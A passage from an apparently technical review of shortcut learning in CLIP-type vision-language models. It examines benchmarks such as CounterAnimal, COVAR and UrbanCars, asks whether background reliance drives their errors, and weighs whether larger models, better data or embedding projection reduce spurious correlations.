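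*Spawrious* uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 images of bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. The prompts also vary the fur, the pose and the time of day. A captioning model then describes each image, and a filter discards those whose captions lack important words such as "dog".

The benchmark has two versions. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images from one training environment and 87% of those from another. In the remaining images, all breeds share a background. The test set puts every breed on a background where it never appeared in training. In the many-to-many version, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. For example, in training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle, while Labradors and corgis appear in snow and on the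 beach. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. Because a jungle background in training narrows the breed to bulldog or dachshund, a model that relies on it will choose from the wrong pair in the test. On the hardest many-to-many set, a small network with standard training classified 47% of images correctly.

Generated images have their own problems. A caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm that the image shows the right breed, and the generator also learned from real images, so it may draw a less typical corgi in an unusual setting. The benchmark bases its difficulty levels on how well a standard classifier performed and offers no theory of why some combinations are harder.

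For zero-shot models, the bigger limitation is that Spawrious uses deliberately chosen correlations. There is no obvious reason why web images would link dachshunds with the jungle. Spawrious is a good test of whether a training method picks up a shortcut, but a CLIP model could do well on it and still rely on many shortcuts learned from web images.

### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to find shortcuts that CLIP-type models already have. They argued that most earlier test sets targeted the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet and so made CLIP look more robust than it is.

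1. They took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed photographs with wrong labels, missing pixels, more than one class of object, or an animal that was mostly hidden or too small.
3. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, water, sky and tree.
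4. They ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's easy group, and the one with the lowest accuracy became its hard group.

The model in the last step was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and it had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of image encoder. The letter gives its size, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. The finished collection has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Wang and colleagues give these examples of the model's accuracy.

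| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear (polar bear) | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Earth | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Hand | 17.02% |

Every CLIP model tested did worse on the hard photographs, and so did every model trained on ImageNet with ordinary supervision. The table below shows some of the results.

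| Image encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLIP-type models* | | | | |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| *Supervised models* | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
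| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these spurious features. Their advantage is smaller when the models being compared do equally well on the easy photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 drops 5 points more than the ImageNet ViT-B/16, and the DataComp model drops less than 2 points more than ConvNeXt-L.

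Researchers still use the drop as evidence of a shortcut. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, says it shows that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

### Choosing photographs by a model's failures

Wang and colleagues selected the photographs in a way that biases the comparison against CLIP. Suppose two models depend equally on backgrounds but have learned different associations. When the background changes, model A loses 20 points on bears and swans and nothing on lizards and frogs, while model B loses 20 points on lizards and frogs and nothing on bears and swans. A benchmark that keeps only the animals on which A loses points will consist of bears and swans, so A will show a drop of 20 points and B will show none. Selecting the animals on which B loses points would reverse the result.

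CounterAnimal's results seem somewhat biased by the choice of CLIP model used to select its photographs. That model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, has the largest drop, at 30.2 points. A ViT-B/32 trained on the larger LAION-2B drops by 24.2 points, and a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M drops by 20.9. Wang and colleagues leave out both ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when they study the effect of scale, to avoid this bias.

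They defend the tilt as deliberate. They wanted to expose CLIP's shortcuts, so they needed a CLIP model to find them, and they argue that the drops in other CLIP models show the problem isn't peculiar to one model. They add that the smaller drops in ImageNet models confirm that the collection captures something specific to CLIP.

The defence supports the claim that CLIP models share weaknesses on these photographs. It doesn't establish that ImageNet models are less prone to shortcuts in general, since that would also require photographs chosen using an ImageNet model's failures. ImageNet models have another advantage here because they trained on labelled examples of all 45 animals, which should help them tell similar species apart on any background.

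Selecting animals this way can also pick up differences that are due to chance. The easy and hard groups average 159 and 132 photographs per animal. At an accuracy of around 70%, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the threshold for keeping an animal. Most of the drops are too large to be due to chance alone, but chance may have added to them. Chance differences would also affect other models, because if the hard group happens to contain more animals in awkward poses, every model will be less accurate on it.

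Some differences between the groups are systematic, because in natural photographs the pose, distance and angle often change with the background. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one on water is usually standing. A vulture in a tree has its wings folded.

### What drove the errors

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to find out how many of the errors on CounterAnimal come from the background. Their method, presented in *Concept Regions Matter* at CVPR 2026, measures which parts of an image a CLIP model uses.

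1. A vision transformer gives every patch of the image its own embedding. The method sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar embeddings, so that one cluster might cover a bird's body and another the water.
2. It computes the similarity $s$ between the whole image and the name of a class.
3. It blocks cluster $k$. The encoder forms the image embedding by taking weighted averages over patches, and the method sets the weights of all patches in the cluster to zero. It then computes the new similarity $s_k$.
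4. It repeats this for every cluster and computes the importance of each one as its share of the total fall in similarity:

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_{j}(s-s_j)}$$

For each misclassified photograph, Agarwal and colleagues applied the method to the wrongly predicted class. They used a segmentation model, which outlines objects, to separate the animal from the background. They counted the error as background-driven or animal-driven depending on where the important regions lay. For animal-driven errors, they asked the language model GPT-4o whether the predicted class looked similar to the true one.

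Agarwal and colleagues studied a CLIP model, a ViT-B/16, that misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set. Most errors (60.4%) came from confusing similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs. They conclude that accuracy is an unreliable measure of how much a model depends on the background.

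These percentages must be shares of the errors, because 60.4% is more than the share of photographs that the model got wrong. As shares of all photographs, background-driven errors come to

$$0.321\times 6.23\%\approx 2.0\%\ \text{(easy)},\qquad 0.466\times 7.26\%\approx 3.4\%\ \text{(hard)}$$

The error rate rises by 14.5 points from easy to hard, and background-driven errors account for only 1.4 of those points, about a tenth of the increase.

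This is probably an underestimate, because the background can also make a model confuse similar species. Suppose a polar bear on grass gets the following similarities, which are invented for illustration.

| | "Ice bear" | "Brown bear" |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the bear | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Contribution of the grass | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The model predicts "brown bear". The animal contributes 0.19 of that label's 0.22 score, so the method would attribute the error to the animal and treat it as a confusion between similar species. But if snow contributed 0.03 to "ice bear" and 0.01 to "brown bear", the same bear on snow would score 0.23 for "ice bear" and 0.20 for "brown bear", and the prediction would be correct. The method misses this effect of the background because it explains the score of only one class, and the prediction depends on the difference between two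 classes' scores.

A technical detail may also make the estimate too low. The 2025 text describes blocking the patches in every layer of the encoder, but the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* mentions only the final layer. By then, earlier layers have mixed information between patches, so the patches covering the bear may already contain information about the grass. The method still compares well with others, since deleting the regions it marks lowers CLIP's accuracy faster than deleting the regions they mark.

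### Changing only the background

Agarwal and colleagues also built their own benchmark, COVAR, in which they changed one factor at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, slugs, submarines and park benches. An image-editing model, Emu2, then placed the contents of each photograph in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, producing 33,000 images. They made 11 more versions of each image by changing its size, viewpoint, position or orientation or by cropping it, for a total of 396,000.

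Changing the background lowered the ViT-B/16 model's accuracy by 23.78 points on average, compared with the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams).

This result and the finding that the background causes few errors on CounterAnimal can both be true. CounterAnimal compares two plausible backgrounds for each animal, whereas COVAR uses 20, some of them absurd, such as a stove in the ocean. A model can therefore depend heavily on backgrounds even if its gap on CounterAnimal comes mainly from poses and similar species.

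COVAR also provides a check on the attribution method. The model misclassified 47.8% of the images with new backgrounds, and the method attributes 15.6% of those errors to the background, or about 7.5% of these images. That is less than a third of the 23.78 points, even though the researchers meant to change only the background. Either the method misses many errors that the background causes, or the editing made the images harder in other ways.

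There is some evidence that the method misses errors. According to the supplement, the most common predictions for images with a railway track, averaged over all classes, were locomotives, bullet trains and freight cars. The model also mistook a barn spider on a beach for a crab. Wrong answers that fit the new setting like this would be unlikely if the edits had only damaged the images.

The editing may also have caused errors. Agarwal and colleagues instructed Emu2 to leave the object intact, and 41 people rated how well it did so at an average of 4.86 out of 5, so gross damage is unlikely. But people may not notice a small change in the pattern of a lizard's scales, and a model may need that pattern to tell one lizard from another. The 23.78-point drop is the difference between results on unedited and edited images, so it includes the effect of any such damage. A better comparison would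 use edited images on both sides, such as a zebra that Emu2 placed on a savanna and the same zebra in a living room, both of which are in COVAR.

Its other changes suggest what else could cause the gap on CounterAnimal. Making the object smaller by extending the scene around it reduced accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the share of background-driven errors from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy to 26.1% but hardly changed the share of background-driven errors. Generative models produced these images too, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that distance and angle can matter as much as background, and that a model relies more on the background when the animal is small. Mirroring or shifting the image made almost no difference.

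### Removing the background

If the background causes the gap on CounterAnimal, removing the background should close the gap. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by cutting out the animal with a segmentation model, placing it on plain grey and cropping the image around it.

Removing the backgrounds shrank the gap between easy and hard photographs from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The gap hardly changed for two other models, at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered collection. Every CLIP model that Rubinstein and colleagues tested still had a gap of more than 5 points without backgrounds. They conclude that the hard photographs may be harder for reasons other than the background, by around 8 to 10 points, and that backgrounds are a factor but perhaps not the main one.

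The gap for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes an outline of the object as an extra input, fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still processes the background.

The way Rubinstein and colleagues chose regions for the grey images seems to have had little effect on the gap. A segmentation model finds many regions in a photograph, and they kept the one for which CLIP gave the highest probability to the true class. In a photograph of a polar bear, that could be the snow, which would keep the gap open artificially. But when they chose the region without the label, using the confidence of several CLIP models' predictions, the gap was 8.8 points instead of 8.5. On Waterbirds, where correct outlines exist, the label-based choice picked something other than the bird in only 5 of 100 images.

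Cropping makes distant animals larger, so size may explain part of the 6.5 points that disappeared for OpenAI's model. The background therefore probably accounts for less than half of this model's gap. That share is well above the tenth that follows from Agarwal and colleagues' figures for a different CLIP model, but well below the whole gap, which the usual reading of CounterAnimal attributes to the background.

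### What a sound test needs

A sound test shows the same object twice and changes one thing. In the notation for counterfactuals, let $X_i(b)$ be the image of object $i$ with background $b$, and $y_i$ its class. The effect of the background on accuracy is then

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[f(X_i(b_{\text{usual}}))=y_i\big]-\mathbf{1}\big[f(X_i(b_{\text{unusual}}))=y_i\big]\Big)$$

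Both images in a pair should come from the same editing process, so that its flaws affect them equally. The backgrounds should be chosen without reference to the failures of any model being compared. Waterbirds comes close to this. It pastes every bird onto an assigned background, so pasting affects all the images, and birds on water should be similar on average to birds on land.

Natural photographs rarely come in such pairs, but a better test design can make them more informative. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) rearranges CounterAnimal into tasks with two similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens. Each animal appears on only one background during training, and the backgrounds are swapped in most of the test photographs. A model that relies on the background will get most of the swapped photographs wrong. If the photographs are merely hard to classify, the model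 should still get about half of them right. These tasks involve training a classifier on top of the model, so they don't measure its zero-shot predictions directly.

The test should also check which features the model used. The difference between two class scores is more informative about this than either score alone, as with the polar bear on grass.

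## The view that larger models and better data are enough

On this view, shortcuts come from narrow data and small models. A dataset that includes gulls on lawns, rooftops and car parks weakens the correlation between gulls and water, and a larger model has more capacity to learn what the pictures share. Nobody has to identify the spurious feature or draw a causal graph. The best early evidence for this view came from CLIP.

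### Effective robustness

Image models trained on ImageNet do much worse on new pictures of the same 1,000 classes. Researchers measure this drop with shifted versions of ImageNet. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered by nearly the same procedure, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects at random angles against random backgrounds. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on seven such test sets as on ImageNet. CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

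Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually also have higher accuracy under shift, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

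where $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many ImageNet-trained models, which gives the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a model's ImageNet accuracy. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, and OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. If a CLIP model scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2, and the curve predicts 63%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

OpenAI's CLIP paper gives a reason to expect this. A zero-shot model has not trained on ImageNet, so it can't have learned correlations that hold only there. Fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet training images raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy under shift, which supports the idea. But a footnote in the paper notes that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations found in both its web data and the test data. The correlation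 between gulls and water is one example.

Effective robustness also has limits as a measure. A model that guesses at random loses no accuracy under distribution shift, so mixing random guesses into a good model's answers raises its effective robustness while lowering its accuracy. The measure also combines every cause of a drop in accuracy. Sketches lack the colour and texture of photographs as well as their backgrounds, so a drop on sketches is weak evidence of reliance on any one shortcut. ObjectNet comes closest to testing the effect of backgrounds, but it also varies the viewing angle.

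### Where the robustness came from

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the choice of training images, captions during training, prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

Earlier work rules out dataset size as the explanation for differences in effective robustness. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness about the same.

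To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one set of models on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. Both sets followed the same trend under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. In more than a hundred experiments, changing the prompts raised effective robustness only when it also lowered accuracy, an effect that random guessing would also produce. Other contrastive methods, applied to ImageNet images alone, gave little or no benefit.

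The remaining explanation was the choice of images. Fang and colleagues trained an image encoder on about 15 million Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection, without any text. They then taught it the ImageNet classes using only the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one class name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions, and had similar effective robustness. Captions therefore seem to help indirectly, by letting researchers train on varied web pictures that nobody has labelled.

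This seems at odds with Xue and colleagues' finding that informative captions make models more robust, but the Flickr text may not be informative enough. One payphone picture is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and its description begins with the photographer's fondness for telephones. A model can learn little from such a caption about which features belong to the payphone.

Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of the training images. Their experiments show that switching datasets changes robustness, but they did not vary diversity on its own, and switching from ImageNet to YFCC changes much more than diversity.

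### Whether the test images resemble the training data

Another explanation is that CLIP had already trained on pictures much like the test images. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model recognised 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data and 35% of those that had nothing similar there.

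They then removed the advantage. For each test image $t$, they measured its similarity $s$ to the closest image in ImageNet's training set $D_{\text{IN}}$, and deleted every LAION image $x$ that was closer:

$$s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in D_{\text{IN}}}s(t,x')$$

Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch cut 8.3 million of about 200 million training images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full set. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

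However, deleting the closest matches still leaves many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) found that at least 6.4% of the pruned data consisted of sketches, paintings and other renditions. This time they trained a classifier to tell renditions from photographs and built a training set from 57 million images that it confidently classified as photographs. The table gives average accuracy on cleaned test sets for CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

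| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP recognises sketches largely because it trained on sketches. This corrects the 2023 result, but it doesn't explain CLIP's robustness on photographs. On ObjectNet and two other sets of photographs, the model trained without renditions was about as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Close matches between training and test images don't explain this robustness either, since deleting the training images closest to ObjectNet in the 2023 experiment lowered accuracy there only from 44.0% to 43.7%.

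To help a model avoid shortcuts, the training data has to include unusual cases. If a model needs drawings of dogs to recognise drawings, it probably needs images of gulls away from water to recognise those. In the 2024 experiments, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so a large collection may need only a modest number of unusual examples. These studies didn't vary backgrounds, however, so this is an extrapolation from their results on style.

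Two other studies found less encouraging results. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, outside natural shifts such as those above, CLIP generally did no better than standard models. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), Wang, Moayeri and colleagues sorted the ImageNet photographs of each class by how strongly the class's usual spurious features appear in them, so that otters in water rank high and otters on land rank low. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-ranking photographs.

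The size of the drop varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and models tended to fail on the same classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* concludes that the data matters far more than the training method, and adds that collecting more of the same data would leave the correlations as strong as before. Almost all 89 models had trained on ImageNet, however, so the comparison shows how little the method mattered and can't show how much better data would help. Zero-shot CLIP did do better on the low-ranking photographs than the general trend predicted, which fits the data explanation. (Confusingly, the paper's introduction describes CLIP as the most biased.)

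### The study of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues tested the view on a much larger scale in 2026, using 194 public CLIP-type models. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. The team measured average accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one spurious feature, and UrbanCars, which has two.

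The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that neither predicts the other.

| Property of the model | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

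Larger models are clearly better on ImageNet, but model size predicts almost nothing about performance on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy is also a weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars, so a model chosen by its ImageNet score may do poorly there.

Larger models often also have better training data and finer patches, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. Increasing size raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average, with gains in 25 of 26 comparisons, but worst-group accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars.

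Model size has no dependable effect on UrbanCars, and the average loss there doesn't show that larger models are worse in general. That average combines 12 gains, 13 losses and one tie, and some of the changes are very large. The 26 comparisons are all the possible pairs within 11 sets of models, so one unusual model can count several times. When the published accuracies are used to split the average by family, the nine comparisons involving SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families trained on a Google dataset, show an average loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 show an average gain of 1.5 points.

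Prompts also affect how strongly scale correlates with robustness. When Sarridis and colleagues used the 80 standard ImageNet prompt templates instead of one, the correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19 for model size and from 0.41 to 0.49 for training-set size. Training-set size still predicts robustness better than model size does, but the finding that model size has "no relationship at all" with robustness holds only for the single template.

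Finer detail seems to help too. In seven matched comparisons, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average, and accuracy fell in six of the seven. Raising the resolution added 3.4 points on average over 25 comparisons. Neither change had a clear effect on CelebA, perhaps because a face fills most of the picture and hair is easy to see at any resolution.

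### What counts as better data

Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on curated data outperformed models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered data by up to 25 points in average worst-group accuracy. That gap is from UrbanCars, where models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set, averaged 78.7% and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered set, averaged 54.1%.

They attribute the gap to curation alone, which goes too far. The averages cover different models, and DFNDR-2B comes from the same work as MobileCLIP2, the family that did best on UrbanCars, so some of the 25 points may come from the models or other parts of their training. Comparisons of other pairs of datasets give conflicting results.

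| Dataset | Selection | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Curated | 77.4% | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| DFN-2B | Curated | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DFNDR-2B | Curated | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

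The most informative comparison is between CommonPool and DataComp, because DataComp is a filtered version of the same pool of web images. Scores with DataComp were 28 points higher on CelebA but no higher on UrbanCars. These figures are also averages over different models, so they aren't conclusive, but they make it doubtful that curation reliably adds 25 points.

One possible reason is that DataComp keeps the pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as good matches. If that model associates gulls with water, it will score a gull on the sea higher than a gull in a car park, and the filter will tend to discard the car park picture, which could have weakened the shortcut. Sarridis and colleagues did not test this. But there is no reason to expect a filter that selects captions matching their images to also balance the backgrounds.

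Including models trained on the smallest dataset strengthens the correlation between dataset size and robustness, because these models fail at almost everything. They were trained on 13 million examples and reached 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2% in the worst group on UrbanCars. The datasets that matter in practice are much larger. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which is five times larger, raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 66.4% to 67.2% for ViT-B/16 encoders and from 52.0% to 66.0% for ViT-B/32 encoders.

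### Why the studies disagree about size

Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite using CounterAnimal, the collection of animals on easy and hard backgrounds. Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on the hard backgrounds, but larger training datasets did not reliably help. They agree with Sarridis and colleagues only about data quality. With a ViT-L/14 encoder, accuracy fell by 16.0 points when the model was trained on LAION-2B and by 10.2 points when it was trained on the curated DFN-2B.

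The disagreement about data is easier to explain. Wang and colleagues compared only datasets of hundreds of millions or billions of images, without the tiny datasets that strengthen the correlation in the larger study. Their datasets also differed in quality, which could easily have hidden a benefit from size. OpenAI's 400 million pairs gave a smaller drop than LAION's 2 billion.

A third study supports Wang and colleagues on model size. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, split CLIP's image embeddings into thousands of components and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to a wrong class. They found more than 220 failures, which involved spurious visual features, writing in the picture, or words with two meanings, such as "crane". Larger models were consistently better at telling true images of a class from these misleading ones.

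Three differences in design could explain the conflict.

1. **The number of spurious features.** CounterAnimal contrasts backgrounds only. In UrbanCars, the worst group often has both a misleading background and a misleading object. Sarridis and colleagues also report results by type of conflict. When only the background was misleading, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.49, nearly as high as the 0.52 for cars with nothing misleading. It fell to 0.25 when only the second object was misleading and to 0.16 when both were. So the two studies roughly agree about backgrounds.
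2. **The choice of models.** Neither CounterAnimal's main comparison nor the study of components included the SigLIP families, which account for the average loss on UrbanCars.
3. **The measure.** Dreyer and colleagues used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true image gets a higher score for the class than a randomly chosen misleading one. Suppose a model separates urban from country cars well but gives every picture a slightly inflated score for "country". The AUROC for "country" stays the same, because all the scores rise together. Worst-group accuracy can collapse, because the urban cars that were close calls now come out as "country".

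The third difference probably matters a good deal. Several CLIP models trained on LAION-2B have results on both benchmarks, so we can compare the tests on the same models. The table lists five of them, from smallest to largest. The first two are about the same size and differ in patch width.

| Encoder | Drop on CounterAnimal | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 24.2 points | 66.0% |
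| ViT-B/16 | 20.0 points | 67.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 points | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 points | 48.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 points | 78.4% |

The drop on CounterAnimal shrinks with each increase in model size. Accuracy on UrbanCars also rises each time, except that ViT-H/14 does far worse than the smaller ViT-L/14. It's hard to see why a model would acquire a severe shortcut at one size and lose it at the next. It seems more likely that ViT-H/14 generally favors one of the two answers, a bias that can change with the prompts and the details of training. Accuracy for each type of car on each background would show whether this is right.

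CounterAnimal has its own bias in favour of large models. A model that classifies nearly every image correctly can show only a small drop in accuracy, even if it depends on backgrounds as much as a less accurate model does. Wang and colleagues say that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, which partly addresses this bias.

### Chat models that answer questions about images and text

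Chat models are much larger than CLIP and learn from far more text, so they are a further test of whether scale removes shortcuts. Many of them also use a CLIP-type image encoder and can inherit its associations. Wang and colleagues tested two early chat models on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers per photograph. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 40.1% on easy backgrounds to 30.1% on hard ones, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 48.0% to 39.7%. These drops are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but the two chat models recognised so few of the animals that their accuracy had less room to fall.

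*The Instinctive Bias* (2024) tested whether a misleading picture could lead a chat model to a wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote questions, each with a correct answer and five tempting wrong ones. The test paired each question with a picture of the correct answer, a picture of a wrong answer or an unrelated picture. LLaVA and GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, were prone to errors when the picture showed a wrong answer. The unrelated pictures are a useful control because they separate the effect of showing a wrong answer from the distraction of having any picture. Still, someone who attaches a picture to a question usually means it to be relevant, so a model that relies on the picture is not always using a shortcut.

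Later work looked for spurious features in more ordinary pictures. *SpurLens* (2025) automates the search and lists candidates for many ImageNet classes, such as a canal for a gondola, a diploma for a graduation cap and a teething toy for a baby pacifier. The pacifier example resembles the association between pacifiers and babies that Yang and colleagues found in CLIP.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns from realistic questions about images and tested 15 models on them. Even the best models of the time frequently relied on these patterns. The paper also reports that improving performance on them somewhat lowered overall performance, and suggests that the models may depend on such correlations quite deeply. These results are evidence against the claim that scale had solved the problem by mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the error rates are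 weak evidence about models in use at the end of 2026.

Language models can learn shortcuts from text alone. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concerns correlations between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. For instance, if nearly every training question with a certain pattern is about geography, a model could use the pattern as a clue that the answer is a place. One could test for this by keeping the pattern but changing the words so that a place no longer makes sense as an answer.

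If a chat model uses a shortcut, its errors should follow the spurious feature. For example, a model that calls a gull a woodpecker mainly in forests is probably using the trees to identify the bird, while one that makes the mistake about as often over the sea has trouble with gulls. Inconsistent answers to close variants of a question don't by themselves prove that a model uses a shortcut, because its output is partly random and it can misread a small detail in one version of a picture.

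## The view that shortcuts can be removed after training without causal inference

Few users can retrain CLIP on better data, but anyone with access to its embeddings can edit them. Several methods assume that the embedding of an image of a gull in a forest already contains the features needed to identify the gull, and that comparing that embedding with two short prompts uses those features poorly. If so, linear algebra might remove the shortcut without a causal graph.

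### Whether the core feature is already there

In *Spurious Feature Eraser*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that CLIP has learned both core features and shortcuts, and that it fails because it relies mainly on the shortcuts to classify images. They tested whether CLIP could distinguish spiders from crabs in generated images. It correctly classified only 42% of spiders on beaches, but accuracy rose to 90% when they removed the background with a segmentation model. They hadn't changed the image encoder, so it could already detect the spiders.

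The same treatment helped much less on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 40.0% to 51.5% for a ViT-B/32 encoder and from 32.9% to 40.8% for a ViT-L/14. The background therefore explains only part of the failure. The class names may also contribute, since "landbird" is probably rare in captions.

Dai and Joshi (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*. Using CLIP embeddings, they compared the worst-group accuracy of zero-shot classification with that of a linear classifier. The linear classifier learns a direction $w$ and a constant $c$ from labelled images, instead of using the difference between the two prompt embeddings, and classifies an image embedding $x$ by the sign of $x\cdot w+c$.

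| Classifier | Waterbirds, ViT | Waterbirds, ResNet | CelebA, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (zero-shot) | 35.7% | 36.1% | – |
| Linear, standard training | 72.3% | 61.4% | 47.2% |
| Linear, extra weight on rare groups | 85.7% | 80.4% | 89.4% |

So the embeddings contain a direction that separates the birds fairly well on either background. But finding it required labelled images, and the best results also required group labels. On CelebA, where blond men are rare in the training set, standard training found a poor direction even with class labels.

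### Removing a direction by projection

Suppose a unit vector $b$ represents the background. Projection subtracts from an embedding its component along $b$:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot b)\,b$$

To remove several directions at once, put them in the columns of a matrix $B$, none of them a combination of the others, and compute

$$x'=\big(I-B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top\big)\,x$$

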